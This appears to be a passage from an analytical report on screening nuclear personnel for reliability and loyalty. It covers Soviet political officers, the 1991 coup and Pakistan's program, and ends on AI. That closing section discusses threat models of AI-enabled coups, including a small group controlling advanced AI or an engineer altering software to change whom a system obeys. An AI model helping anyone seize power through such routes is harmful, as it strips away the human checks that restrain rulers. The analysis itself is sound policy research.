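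According to Abrams, officials reviewed a recruit's dossier before assigning him to a training program. They reserved demanding services, such as the air force and the strategic rocket forces (which operated the land-based long-range missiles), for intelligent recruits with "sound" political backgrounds. Abrams took this from a single book, Andrew Cockburn's *The Threat*, and did not explain what made a background sound. Membership of the Komsomol, the Party's youth league, presumably helped.

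Abrams also wrote that the Soviet forces selected nuclear personnel by ethnicity. Russians made up barely half of the population but held most of the sensitive nuclear posts. This is weak evidence without a figure for "most", which could mean 55 percent or 95 percent. Even a large majority might have another cause. Suppose, for illustration, that 75 percent of engineering graduates who spoke fluent Russian were themselves Russian. Officials who hired from this group without considering ethnicity would still have filled about three-quarters of the technical posts with Russians. Abrams could not rule out this explanation because he relied on a private communication from one specialist and a press quotation from another.

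If the preference was deliberate, officials may have feared that other nationalities would side with their own republics against Moscow. Selecting by nationality would not have helped them identify a Russian officer who drank too much or was willing to join a coup.

Officials also considered health and, increasingly, psychology. Petrov (1976), in *The Psychological Screening of Specialists*, argued that a man's suitability for a military job should depend on his psychological traits as well as his health, his social background and his "moral-political" record. Petrov, a general in the tank troops, took the political criterion for granted and had to make a case for the psychological one. He complained that military schools did not always apply scientific criteria when they admitted cadets. (The CIA dated its translation 1976, but the article may be several years older, since the newest work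 Petrov cited was from 1969.)

Petrov described a flight school applicant who was eager to fly, did very well in his tests and passed the medical board. Psychologists found him weak in some traits that a pilot needs and did not recommend him. A credentials board overruled them, and the school dismissed him within a year because he could not fly well enough. Petrov also cited a colleague's finding that 35 percent of the anti-tank missile operators who arrived in one unit could not cope with their duties, although all of them wanted to do the work.

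This argument was awkward in a system that valued commitment so highly, because it meant a patriotic volunteer might be wrong for the job. Petrov reported that special screening in aviation had cut failures for poor flying from 15 to 4.5 percent. He gave no comparison group, so better teaching may explain part of the fall. His examples were pilots and anti-tank crews, so they don't show how missile officers were screened. Abrams cited Soviet articles from 1984 and 1985 on stress and psychological selection, and thought screening similar to the American program was "probably in place" for nuclear personnel.

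Drinking would have been hard to screen out. Abrams reported that officers and noncommissioned officers might account for more than three-quarters of the alcoholics and heavy drinkers in the Soviet armed forces. Soldiers attended training on the dangers of alcohol twice a year. The armed forces monitored and treated problem drinkers and could discharge them. A national anti-alcohol campaign that began in 1985 created a black market without measurably reducing consumption. These reports describe the armed forces as a whole, and nuclear units may have drunk less. But if officials had chosen officers only for their politics, they would still have chosen many heavy drinkers.

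### Political officers in a missile battery

The Party monitored military units through political officers, who answered to it for a unit's political conduct. A political officer was formally subordinate to the unit's commander, but Henderson (1970), in *U.S.S.R., Military Professionalism and Political Integration*, reported that the officer was independent in practice and that the commander's promotion depended on the officer's evaluation. The Main Political Administration, which ran these officers, was both part of the Defense Ministry and a department of the Party's Central Committee.

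In 1961 an article in a classified bulletin for missile officers explained how to organize political work in their units. The CIA (1962) obtained and translated the article but did not name its writer. Missile units were widely scattered, so the writer wanted much of this work done within each battery, a small unit that prepared and launched missiles.

After a Central Committee resolution of August 1960, the Party set up organizations inside batteries. One battery that the writer praised had eight Party members, who devoted "painstaking study to the strong and weak sides of the men" in order to educate them better. Someone who studied a technician that closely might notice that he drank, did not understand the fuel system or doubted the Party. Americans in the reliability program also have to report on one another, but not as members of a ruling party.

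In another battery, the captain in command worked with the Party secretary, a senior lieutenant, and the Komsomol secretary, a junior sergeant, to draw up the plan for political work. The battalion's political officer also took part, and the captain needed that officer's approval for the plan.

Much of it was really technical training. Before a full launch drill, batteries held question-and-answer evenings about the equipment, went over the safety rules and organized competitions between crews. Officers were expected to review the mistakes afterwards and assess each soldier. The commander-in-chief of the missile troops wanted half of these drills held at night.

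The writer insisted that political workers must themselves understand the missile, and quoted Lenin's warning that a Communist who cannot direct specialists by studying their subject in detail "is often harmful". About two-thirds of the officers in missile units were engineers and technicians, many of them recent graduates of military schools. The writer thought young officers often needed more political education as well as deeper study of the equipment. An officer was expected to have technical knowledge and do political work, however loyal or skilled he was.

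When people damaged equipment, the writer usually blamed ignorance of the machinery and the instructions, along with negligence by those responsible. The table compares the failures in the article with the American program's categories.

| Failure in Soviet missile units | Nearest American category |
|---|---|
| A unit put two expensive missiles out of action while unloading them | Negligence |
| Soldiers and the commander of the guard left a missile unguarded | Negligence |
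| Soldiers walked away from units on combat duty | Negligence |
| A private revealed secret information in a letter to his parents | Security violation |
| Soldiers got drunk | Alcohol abuse |

None of these people had criticized the Party or tried to defect, as far as the article shows. The remedies were often political, such as lectures on vigilance and pressure from comrades, but an American commander would also have wanted to prevent these failures. Soviet political workers therefore did some of the work of a reliability program.

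They also had to instill "a burning hatred of American imperialism" in missile soldiers, a kind of task that the American program does not assign to anyone. The purpose may have been similar to that of the American requirement of a positive attitude toward nuclear duty, since crews who hate the enemy are probably more willing to launch.

The criticism in this article is more credible than the praise. The bulletin was secret and meant for Soviet officers, and the writer named several units that had performed badly. The writer credited one battery's excellent launches partly to close cooperation between its commander and the Party organization, but an able commander might have had both a better crew and better relations with the Party. Henderson, by contrast, reported that professional officers often deeply resented political supervision, partly because it made them less proficient at their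 own work.

### The troops who kept the warheads

According to Western sources cited by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the KGB, the Soviet security service, had custody of the warheads until the late 1960s. However, *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) dates the Defense Ministry's responsibility for them to 1958, when the ministry's new 12th Main Directorate took them over. Early missiles stood on duty without warheads. After an order, the directorate's troops would have brought the warheads from storage and attached them. A missile crew that wanted to launch on its own would therefore have needed help from a separate organization.

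The KGB also had special departments inside the armed forces. According to FAS, they protected nuclear and other military secrets and relied heavily on informers among the soldiers.

The Soviet Union probably did not require everyone at a warhead storage base to be a Party member. Saichuk, in *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*, described one base in Ukraine with more than 100 officers, about 60 warrant officers, 700 conscripts and 430 civilian workers. Most conscripts were about 18 to 20, an age at which people usually belonged to the Komsomol and had not yet joined the Party. The Soviet Union could have required membership of the officers who checked and assembled the warheads, but this remains unproven because Saichuk mentions "increased requirements" for the personnel without listing them.

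Two incidents in Saichuk's account show what commanders expected of these troops. In late 1975 the Chief of the General Staff, General Viktor Kulikov, visited a missile division and gave a spoken order for four warheads. In peacetime, the base could release warheads only on the Chief's written order. The head of the base refused, then asked to speak to Kulikov alone because the matter was top secret. Kulikov withdrew the order and admitted the officer was right.

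Kulikov was the only person entitled to order the transfer, but the officer still held him to the written rule. Someone chosen only to please his superiors might have handed over the warheads. Major Hering lost his career for asking a question about launch orders, while Saichuk reports no punishment for the officer who refused Kulikov. However, only the Soviet officer could point to a rule that settled the matter. Saichuk gives no source for the story, and it may have been embellished in retelling.

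The second incident took place in 1976, when Lieutenant General Armenopolov, who commanded an army in Belarus, inspected a warhead base and the vehicles that served its missiles. He found that 90 percent of the missile-loading vehicles had flat tires and that some had no batteries. He declared an alert and ordered the troops to deliver six warheads within four hours, but after 14 hours no vehicle had managed to leave.

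Armenopolov brought visitors whom the head of the special department had not approved. When the department head threatened to report him, Armenopolov posted his chief of signals at the console to stop anyone from calling headquarters or Moscow until the test was over. The army's military council then dismissed the commanders of the base and the vehicle unit, although they had patrons in Moscow.

In this case competence mattered more than connections, but only after someone broke the rules to expose the problem. Strict secrecy had helped the unit hide its condition. Elsewhere, officers stored cans of gasoline in the warhead compartment of a vehicle. The vehicle caught fire during a demonstration in February 1982, and the officers hid the loss from their command until 1986.

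### August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior officials had President Mikhail Gorbachev confined to his holiday residence in Crimea, and the next day they declared a state of emergency. The coup collapsed within three days. The plotters included the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chairman of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. Probably few people in the country had passed more political screening than these two men, and Gorbachev himself had promoted both. They were also Russians, so a preference for Russians could not have excluded them.

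The August 1991 coup immediately raised the question of who controlled the Soviet nuclear weapons, because the plotters were reported to have seized Gorbachev's secret launch instructions. The officers who looked after his launch equipment at his residence in Crimea were supposed to obey only him, but they had to coordinate their activities there with the KGB, whose chairman was one of the plotters.

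Weeks later, two experts described the launch system to a US Senate subcommittee, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup*. Gennady Pavlov, who had worked on Soviet nuclear systems for 30 years, said that the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff all had to authorize a launch, except in retaliation for a nuclear attack. The commanders of the navy, the air force and the rocket forces also had to approve it. Electronic locks on long-range weapons also required codes from the leadership. Pavlov concluded that the plotters could not have launched those missiles at the United States even if they had wanted to.

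Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, agreed that Soviet safeguards were stricter than those of any other nuclear power. He testified that the three service commanders had "decided among themselves" to disobey any launch order from the plotters. But he found it "unsettling" that the main obstacle to a launch had been the opposition of individual commanders.

Blair's worry is hard to dismiss because the Soviet system, like the two-person rule, was weakest against people who acted together. In August 1991, one of the three people who had to authorize a launch belonged to the conspiracy, and the conspirators had detained another. Codes from the leadership offer less protection when some leaders have been captured or have changed sides. If the service commanders had also joined the plot, much of the protection that Pavlov described would have disappeared.

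Blair was neither a Soviet officer nor a party to the commanders' agreement, and the newspaper report does not explain how he learned of it. The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup, and Gorbachev made him defense minister a few days later. This makes Shaposhnikov's refusal plausible, but it does not independently confirm that the three commanders had an agreement. No launch order came, so nobody knows whether all three would have kept to it.

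If they did make such an agreement, it depended on senior commanders talking to one another without their minister's knowledge. Talmadge argued that rulers who fear coups try to prevent such talks, but in this case the talks might have stopped a nuclear launch.

The security of the shorter-range weapons depended even more on the people who held them. Pavlov said that the Soviet Union's 15,000 tactical weapons, designed for the battlefield, had fewer locks and were easier to move. Abrams reported that the Soviet military had begun moving weapons out of potentially dangerous regions before the coup. By storing them in the Russian interior, the military relied less on the loyalty of people in republics that wanted to leave the Union.

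### Loyalty to the Party or to its leader

The coup also makes it harder to call Soviet political screening simply a test of loyalty, because the screening could have aimed at loyalty to the Party as an institution or to whoever led it.

The way the Party organized political control favors the first interpretation. Political officers belonged to a department of the Central Committee, not a leader's private guard, and Party organizations in the batteries could outlast any leader. The 1961 article included instructions for political workers to spread Nikita Khrushchev's statements about the missile troops, but the Party kept control of the armed forces after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. A missile officer who had admired Khrushchev could keep his post under the next leader and study that leader's speeches.

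The Party did not choose its leaders democratically, so loyalty to it usually meant obedience to the few people at the top. The CIA's *Staffing Problems and Procedures in the Soviet Union* (1963) describes them as a self-perpetuating group that answered to nobody else. The Presidium, the Party's ruling committee at the time, had the final word on appointments and promotions throughout the state. The CIA thought the Presidium needed direct control over key posts because its power had little basis in law. An officer who wanted promotion therefore had good reason to please the current leaders, whatever he thought of the Party's ideals.

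The two kinds of loyalty were hard to tell apart until the leaders disagreed. Henderson wrote that the armed forces reportedly played the decisive part in three leadership struggles, in 1953, 1955 and 1957. In 1957 Khrushchev's rivals had a majority in the Presidium, but he appealed to the larger Central Committee and won with the help of the defense minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov. Both sides claimed to speak for the Party, so an officer could not decide whom to obey by loyalty to the Party alone. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov a few months later. Zhukov's support had shown that he could help decide who ruled the country.

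Long membership of the Party also did little to distinguish the people who were dangerous to a leader, because nearly everyone senior enough to threaten one had belonged for decades. Zhukov had joined in 1919 and Marshal Ivan Konev in 1918, according to Henderson's figures, while Leonid Brezhnev, who succeeded Khrushchev as the Party's leader, joined only in 1931.

Yazov and Kryuchkov were plainly disloyal to Gorbachev, who in 1991 was both president and head of the Party. They could still claim to be loyal to the Soviet system, since they said they were acting to save the Union from collapse. Their behavior fits the view that a career in the Party produced attachment to the system more reliably than attachment to its leader.

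The service commanders' reported refusal is harder to interpret because they may have been loyal to Gorbachev, considered the plotters' orders illegal or expected the coup to fail. They may also have thought that no political quarrel could justify a nuclear launch, a conclusion that a sober and sensible officer could reach whatever his politics. Soviet newspapers soon took up the subject. JPRS's *Soviet Union Military Affairs* (1991), a US government collection of translations, lists a 6 September *Izvestiya* article titled "Military Discipline vs. Conscience in Coup".

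On the whole, the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union screened ordinary missile and warhead officers for acceptance of Party rule, along with technical skill. Personal loyalty to the leader mattered more in the highest posts, where the leader made or approved the appointments himself. Screening for those posts failed Gorbachev in 1991.

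## What Pakistan screened for

Pakistan's screening program shares its name and many of its checks with the American one, but officials also look into employees' politics and religion. A military-run secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), administers the country's nuclear program and screens the people who work in it. SPD officers say they want to keep religious fanatics away from the weapons. Their army has seized power more than once, so they may have other reasons to care about a candidate's politics.

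### Why the program began

While Pakistan was developing the bomb, nobody checked its scientists closely. Feroz Khan, a former nuclear official, wrote that managers had no authority to question the scientists' motives or practices because the work mattered so much. Kampani reported in *Nuclear Watch—Pakistan* that, according to Pakistani observers, the laboratories answered to the military only in name from the mid-1970s until the nuclear tests of 1998.

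One of these scientists, Abdul Qadeer (A. Q.) Khan, directed the secret purchasing network that obtained technology for the weapons program. He later used a similar network to supply Libya, North Korea and Iran with designs and materials for enriching uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016).

Pakistani government sources said that scientists at A. Q. Khan's laboratory had probably shared technology with Iran for money and career advantage. Whether this was a failure of screening depends on who knew about it. If the sources were right, a fairly basic reliability check might have helped, since unexplained wealth is one of the things American commanders worry about. A check on patriotism might have missed Khan, because few people had done more for Pakistan's bomb.

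But most foreign observers doubted that the scientists could have made such deals without at least tacit approval from the military or its intelligence agencies. If the generals approved, A. Q. Khan was carrying out their policy, and they had no reason to screen him out. Kampani, writing while Pakistan was still investigating, considered neither version proven.

Two other scientists caused alarm because of their beliefs. In August 2001 Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, both retired from Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. According to the Congressional Research Service, they discussed bomb design, the infrastructure a weapons program needs, and devices that spread radioactive material. After American officials told Pakistan's government about these contacts, it detained and questioned both men. It put them under house arrest in 2002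 but did not prosecute them.

Mahmood's superiors demoted him in 1999, partly because of his radical views. He then retired early and founded the organization through which he dealt with al-Qaeda. The demotion may have reduced his access to secrets, but he kept the knowledge he already had. This helps explain why intelligence agencies now monitor scientists after they retire. The case made officials more aware of the danger from insiders and led them to change their personnel policy.

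The United States also pressed Pakistan to act. In March 2001 General Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a coup two years earlier, moved A. Q. Khan into a nominal advisory post. Musharraf was tired of feuding among the senior scientists and was also responding to American complaints about Khan's laboratory. After the attacks of 11 September, Secretary of State Colin Powell offered help with nuclear security. Feroz Khan wrote that the SPD accepted training but declined technology it considered intrusive. American help reportedly covered personnel reliability.

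The screening program started in 2003 or 2004, according to "Some people sacked to keep N-programme safe", a 2015 report in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. By then, Pakistan had removed at least 12 people linked to A. Q. Khan. The army also had a more immediate reason to worry about its own ranks, because air force and army officers tried to kill Musharraf twice in 2003, according to Hoodbhoy and Mian's *Securing Pakistan's Nuclear Arsenal* (2016), and a purge of military personnel with links to militants followed.

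### What officials check

Dawn reported that the SPD periodically checks the family background, education, political affiliation and religious inclinations of everyone in the nuclear program. Hoodbhoy and Mian, two physicists who have long criticized Pakistan's nuclear policy, add psychological well-being and personal finances to that list.

Feroz Khan said that officials review security clearances every year, every six months or every three months. He did not explain who gets which schedule, though people in the most sensitive posts presumably face the most frequent reviews. Counterintelligence teams watch employees from day to day, and the SPD's security division monitors officials' movements.

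Some job applicants have reportedly had to answer questions about their religious lives. Hoodbhoy and Mian list five topics:

- the applicant's sect within Sunni Islam, with a column marked "any other" for everyone else
- the name of any spiritual leader the applicant follows
- the mosque where the applicant prays on Fridays, and who leads the prayers there
- how many times a day the applicant prays
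- membership of a religious party

This list follows the words "it is said" and has no named source, so it is weaker evidence than the statements SPD officials made on the record.

The table compares what is publicly known about the two countries' programs.

| | United States | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Checked | Checked |
| Personal finances | Checked | Checked |
| Alcohol and drugs | Checked | Not mentioned |
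| Political affiliation | Not a criterion | Checked |
| Religion | Not a criterion | Checked |
| Published standards | Detailed manual | General descriptions |
| Published removals | Figures by cause for 1975 to 1990 | No figures |

The missing reference to alcohol and drugs is striking because the two accounted for about two-fifths of American removals between 1975 and 1990. Pakistani officials may check for both without saying so, perhaps under the heading of health or behavior. But in public they explain the program mostly in terms of ideology and national security.

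Under the National Command Authority Act of 2010, the SPD can also investigate suspicious conduct, and people who leak secret information can go to prison for up to 25 years. The law covers retired personnel too, so it would apply to someone in Mahmood's position today.

Outsiders can't be sure what the program is called. Feroz Khan wrote that Pakistan had a Personnel Reliability Program for the military and an identical Human Reliability Program for civilians, but Hoodbhoy and Mian reverse the names.

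*Pakistan's Overview of Nuclear Security Regime* (2024), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a program much like an American one. Its purpose is to identify "at-risk employees before they become a threat", and people in sensitive jobs must be balanced in personality, behavior and health. The overview does not mention politics or religion. The SPD may have dropped those checks since 2015, but the ministry first published the overview for an international conference and may have left out what foreign readers would question.

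### The engineer who handed out pamphlets

The most detailed public account of a dismissal dates from November 2007, when SPD officials spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. An unnamed two-star general described an electronics engineer who had distributed pamphlets for an ultraconservative religious party and urged colleagues to go with him to its rallies at a local mosque.

He had broken no law. His superiors first warned him by transferring him out of a sensitive area. When he carried on, they dismissed him. Security agents kept watching him afterwards, and the general knew that he tutored students in a small room at the side of his house.

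"We don't mind people being religious," the general said, but the SPD did not want people with "extreme thoughts". Feroz Khan told the same newspaper that the system could tell a "fundo", or fundamentalist, from someone who was "simply pious".

The general could reasonably object to an engineer recruiting colleagues at a nuclear installation, because a militant group would look for helpers in much the same way, and the engineer ignored a warning. But the general didn't say whether he would also have dismissed someone who handed out pamphlets for a secular party or one the army liked, so we can't tell whether the engineer lost his job for recruiting or for his choice of party. The general chose this case to reassure a foreign newspaper, so it may be one of the easier ones to defend.

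Hoodbhoy and Mian doubt that anyone can draw the general's distinction reliably. They think no questionnaire can separate a devout, peaceful Muslim with very conservative beliefs from one who thinks faith justifies violence. Long beards and prayer marks on the forehead have become common in Pakistan's nuclear institutions, so they no longer make anyone stand out. An extremist may also hide his views.

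A hypothetical example shows how much such hiding can weaken the screening. Suppose 12,000 employees answer the questions about prayer and mosques, and 3,000 report strict observance. If 10 employees would help militants and all 10 are in that group, about one in 300 of the group is dangerous, compared with one in 1,200 of all employees, so officials have good reason to look at the group more closely. But if seven of the helpers pretend to be less observant, the rate in the group falls to about one in 1,000. Officials would then be investigating thousands of honest believers even though their group was hardly more dangerous than the workforce as a whole.

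Watching what people do is more promising, and the SPD apparently caught the engineer that way. But it works best against people who campaign openly, and someone planning to help militants has strong reasons to hide their views.

In March 2015 Tahir Raza Naqvi, a retired brigadier who worked for the SPD, confirmed that "some people" had lost their jobs for failing the screening. He told Dawn that the SPD had filtered out people with "negative tendencies" that could have affected national security, and called these people "incorrigible". He would not say how many there were or why they had failed.

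"Negative tendencies" could cover a gambling habit, sympathy for the Taliban or a dislike of generals. The word "incorrigible" suggests that the SPD first tried to change people's behavior, as it did with the engineer. Without numbers or reasons for the removals, nobody outside the SPD can look for a pattern in them.

### Three readings of the program

Pakistani officials present the program as protection against insiders, adapted to a country where the most dangerous insiders are likely to be religious militants. Feroz Khan also took this danger seriously, although he thought Western fears about the arsenal were greatly exaggerated.

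Several cases support the officials. A former member of the Army Medical Corps led an attack on the army's headquarters in 2009. After gunmen held out for 18 hours at a naval base in Karachi in 2011, naval officials told a parliamentary committee that insiders had been involved. In 2012 a court-martial convicted Brigadier Ali Khan of ties to Hizb-ut-Tahrir, a radical organization that wants a global caliphate. He reportedly came from a family with three generations of military service and had a strong professional record. An ordinary reliability check would probably have missed him, so there was good reason to ask about political ties.

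These men did not work in the nuclear program, as far as Hoodbhoy and Mian report. They also found no credible evidence that militants had ever obtained nuclear material from Pakistan. That is consistent with effective screening, but guards, locks and secrecy may have been enough to keep militants out without it. And if extremists can rise to brigadier, some may end up doing the screening. Khalid Kidwai, the first head of the SPD, conceded that the SPD was "not an island" but very much part of the wider military.

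Some read the questions about religion more critically, as a way for officials to decide what kind of Muslim may work on the bomb. General Zia-ul-Haq, who ruled for about a decade after his 1977 coup, charged the army with defending a conservative form of Sunni Islam as well as the country's borders. Recruiting stations displayed banners calling for faith, piety and jihad. Members of the Ahmadi minority left the armed forces, fewer Christians joined, and an officer's sect began to matter.

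According to Hoodbhoy and Mian, Shia applicants for nuclear jobs seem to face discouragement. If so, the threat from the Pakistani Taliban cannot explain it, because the Taliban are a Sunni movement. Officials might fear that Shias would sympathize with Iran, but that suspicion would be based on an applicant's community rather than on anything the applicant had done.

The long beards and prayer marks are also evidence against this reading, since the SPD would presumably have noticed them if it were trying to enforce a single religious outlook. It seems to tolerate open conservatism, as the general claimed, but not organized politics. The evidence about Shias is also thin because it comes mainly from the form's "any other" column.

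The program may also protect the army's hold on the arsenal. The SPD is a military body with more than 100 senior officers among its key staff. Kampani called the army "a state within a state", accountable only to its own corporate interests. Hoodbhoy and Mian distinguish between a mainstream army, which wants to keep its political power and financial privileges, and "Allah's army", a leaderless current of officers who want a state under Islamic law. By removing Islamists, the SPD protects the mainstream generals from these rivals as well as keeping the bomb from militants.

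Dismissing the engineer would serve both purposes, which makes the generals' motives hard to establish. A clearer test would be how the SPD treats an engineer who is secular, sober and solvent but campaigns for civilian control of the army. He would be no more likely than his colleagues to help the Taliban, so if the SPD removed him, it would be protecting the generals. No such case is public, but the SPD could easily identify him because it checks everyone's political affiliation, not only membership of religious parties.

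The threat from militants best explains how the program began, but it does not justify everything the SPD reportedly asks, particularly about sect. Army officers define "extreme" and "negative" in private, and are unlikely to define them in a way that threatens the army, even if the army never set out to protect its own position.

### Loyal to whom?

Feroz Khan wrote in a later book that the SPD has to rely on the "rationality and loyalty" of people with sensitive nuclear duties. It matters a great deal whom they are supposed to be loyal to, because Pakistan's army has taken power from elected governments.

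When Musharraf, the army chief, overthrew the elected government in 1999, any officers guarding nuclear components should have regarded his orders as unlawful if they were loyal to the constitution, but kept obeying him if they were loyal to the army. A screen for allegiance to the state would have filled the nuclear forces with people who might resist a coup, so the generals who were about to stage one are unlikely to have wanted it.

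A few months after he seized power in that coup, Musharraf formalized Pakistan's nuclear command by establishing the National Command Authority, which sets nuclear policy and decides whether to use the weapons. The prime minister chairs it, and its members include senior ministers and the military chiefs. A launch requires a consensus, and the chair has the final vote. Formally, a nuclear officer therefore serves a body under civilian leadership.

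Loyalty to the army as an institution seems to have mattered more than loyalty to Musharraf. Kidwai led the SPD from its creation in 1999 until the end of 2013, under Musharraf and then the civilian governments that followed. If he had owed his post to personal loyalty to Musharraf, he would probably have lost it when Musharraf fell. Soviet missile officers similarly had to accept the Party's rule but could outlast any of its leaders.

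The army's acceptance of a coup depended on who led it. In 1995 the authorities arrested Major General Zahirul Islam Abbasi and 38 other officers for plotting against Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto. Zia in 1977 and Musharraf in 1999 carried out successful coups as army chief, when they could rely on the chain of command. An officer who obeyed his superiors without question would have stayed out of Abbasi's plot but gone along with both successful coups.

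Hoodbhoy and Mian recall a conversation that suggests some officers identified strongly with the army. In 1989, seven senior officers visited one of them at his university to discuss nuclear strategy. One officer said Pakistan should use the weapons only if the army faced defeat, because "we cannot allow ourselves to be dishonored", and the others agreed. They spoke of the army's honor and not of the cities that a nuclear war would destroy, though this was only one conversation, years before the screening program existed.

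### The command changes of 2025

In November 2025 the 27th Amendment to Pakistan's constitution gave the army chief more influence over the nuclear forces. It made him Chief of Defence Forces, above the navy and the air force, in addition to his existing post. Field Marshal Asim Munir took the title in December. The amendment also abolished the post of Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, whose holder had managed the nuclear forces, and replaced it with a Commander of the National Strategic Command. South Asian Voices called this the first major change in the organization of these forces since 2000.

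Under the *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan), the prime minister appoints the commander for three years on the army chief's recommendation. The commander must be a general in the army, which rules out navy and air force officers. The prime minister can presumably reject a candidate but apparently can't choose someone the army chief has not recommended.

No court may question the commander's appointment "on any ground whatsoever", and the usual rules for retiring and removing generals do not apply to him. The prime minister does set the commander's terms of service, which may leave some room for civilian control. But the same amendment weakened the courts more generally, according to JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025), because judges who refuse a transfer now risk disciplinary proceedings.

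The post stayed empty for almost eight months. On 24 July 2026, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed Aamer Raza, until then the army's chief of general staff, according to The Express Tribune's *PM appoints Gen Aamer as CNSC* (2026).

Rana Banerji, a former Indian intelligence official, thinks Raza benefited from his loyalty to Munir during the unrest of 2023. Raza had taken over the army's corps in Lahore that May, a week after rioters set fire to its commander's residence. Yet Banerji (2026), in *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief*, also writes that Raza was promoted ahead of two generals who were considered closer to Munir. This suggests that loyalty was not the only criterion.

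According to Zee News' *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?*, Raza had never served in the SPD or the army's strategic forces and stood eighth on the seniority list. This could mean that Munir gave up some nuclear expertise to get a man he trusted. But Raza was still qualified, since he had held one of the army's most important operational posts and had helped to set up its new rocket force. Zee News is also Indian, and commentators in India, Pakistan's main rival, may be quick to see favoritism in Pakistan's army.

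Commentators disagree about how much the amendment changed. The National Command Authority still decides on the use of the weapons and the prime minister still chairs it, so The Wire, an Indian news site, went too far when it claimed that the amendment placed all nuclear authority in Munir's hands. An article in Asia Times called the new post "organizational housekeeping" and argued that ultimate authority had not moved. This is right about the formal decision to launch, but it overlooks the army chief's new say over who runs the nuclear forces. Parliament may have more to change, since The Quint, another Indian site, reported in 2026 that the law on the National Command Authority still reflected the old military hierarchy.

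There is no public sign that Pakistan has changed the screening criteria themselves. But Banerji expects the head of the SPD to report to Raza. In that case, the officers who decide which political views are too extreme for nuclear work would answer to a commander whose appointment required the army chief's recommendation. If the prime minister and the army chief gave conflicting orders, those officers would have strong career reasons to obey the army chief.

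## What a regime with automated state functions would demand of its operators

A Pakistani general who wanted to take over the government would need soldiers to occupy buildings and block roads, and officers to pass on his orders. Rulers have always depended on other people like this. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence restrains even harsh governments, and that artificial intelligence (AI) could end it.

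As Kulveit and colleagues describe it, a state needs its citizens' taxes and labor, and it needs people to serve as soldiers and police. If a ruler treats the population badly enough, the army and police may overthrow him or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. A ruler would have less reason to worry about this if machines did most of the policing and fighting and AI produced most of the taxable wealth. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to one that lives on oil revenue and can use it to buy the support of the army and the elite without relying much on its citizens.

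In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar similarly argued that a small group in control of advanced AI might no longer need the many people whose cooperation a coup has usually required. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among the dangers governments should prepare for.

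Supporters of the "replacement doctrine", described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), do not expect changes on this scale. They think AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order. No state has yet automated most of its functions, so any account of what such a state would demand of its operators is partly guesswork.

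### The people who would remain

Even a highly automated regime would probably keep people in four jobs, at least at first. One person might hold several of them.

| Job | What the holder could do by refusing | What an unreliable holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorizing major actions | Block an order | Approve something harmful without understanding it |
| Maintaining the system | Let it break down | Damage it through carelessness |
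| Updating the system | Keep a legal limit that the ruler wants to remove | Install a faulty or hostile version |
| Switching it off | Keep it running against the ruler's wishes | Shut down a vital service by mistake |

The person who updates the system may be the most powerful of the four, because changing the software could change whom it obeys. A general who wanted to overthrow a ruler would have to persuade his troops, but an engineer might only have to get a change past whoever checks the software.

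Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to appeal to rulers who value control because, "if successfully controlled", it would not build its own power base or challenge authority out of conviction, whereas the remaining human operators could still do both.

### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an order takes effect only if every operator carries it out. If there are *n* operators, and each independently refuses an unlawful order with probability *r*, the chance that all of them comply is

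(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

The table compares operators who each have a 20 percent chance of refusing with operators whom a loyalty screen has brought down to 2 percent. (Both figures are invented.)

| Number of operators | All comply, *r* = 20% | All comply, *r* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 94% |
| 20 | 1% | 67% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | About 1 in 600 million |

With 1,000 operators, the ruler almost certainly fails even after very effective screening. To get even odds, he would have to reduce each person's chance of refusing to about one in 1,400. Interviews, informers or party records seem unlikely to achieve that. But if automation reduced the 1,000 operators to three, he would have roughly even odds without any loyalty screening.

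Screening matters most to him when the number of operators is intermediate. With 20 operators, it raises the plan's chance of success from almost no chance to two in three.

A ruler can also replace people who refuse. Suppose each post has one substitute, who decides independently and also has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The order fails at a post only if both people refuse, which happens 4 percent of the time. The ruler would find someone to comply at all three posts 88 percent of the time, and at all 20 posts 44 percent of the time. Three substitutes are also much easier to find quietly than 20.

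### When operators refuse together

These figures change greatly if operators influence one another. Suppose 20 operators always act as a group, with a 20 percent chance that they all refuse and an 80 percent chance that they all comply. Each person is as likely to refuse as before, but the ruler's chance of success rises from 1 percent to 80 percent, the same as if there were only one operator.

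A ruler who picks operators from one family, region or party may benefit in two ways, because they are less likely to refuse orders and more likely to think alike. But if that group turns against him, he could lose all of them at once.

The effect reverses when a ruler needs most of his people but not every one. Suppose he sends 1,000 soldiers to clear a square, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing. About 800 will obey, almost certainly between 760 and 840. If 700 are enough, he has little to fear. But if the soldiers all follow one another's lead, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody obeys. A ruler who depends on large forces therefore has good reason to fear refusals that spread, and replacing those forces with machines would remove that fear.

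An agreement to refuse still matters among a few operators because it can raise *r* itself. An operator who knows that two colleagues will also refuse has less reason to fear being punished alone. The reported pact among the Soviet service commanders in August 1991 may have worked this way. A ruler with three operators could try to prevent such a pact by keeping them apart, which would be far easier than keeping 1,000 soldiers from talking.

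### Loyalty or reliability?

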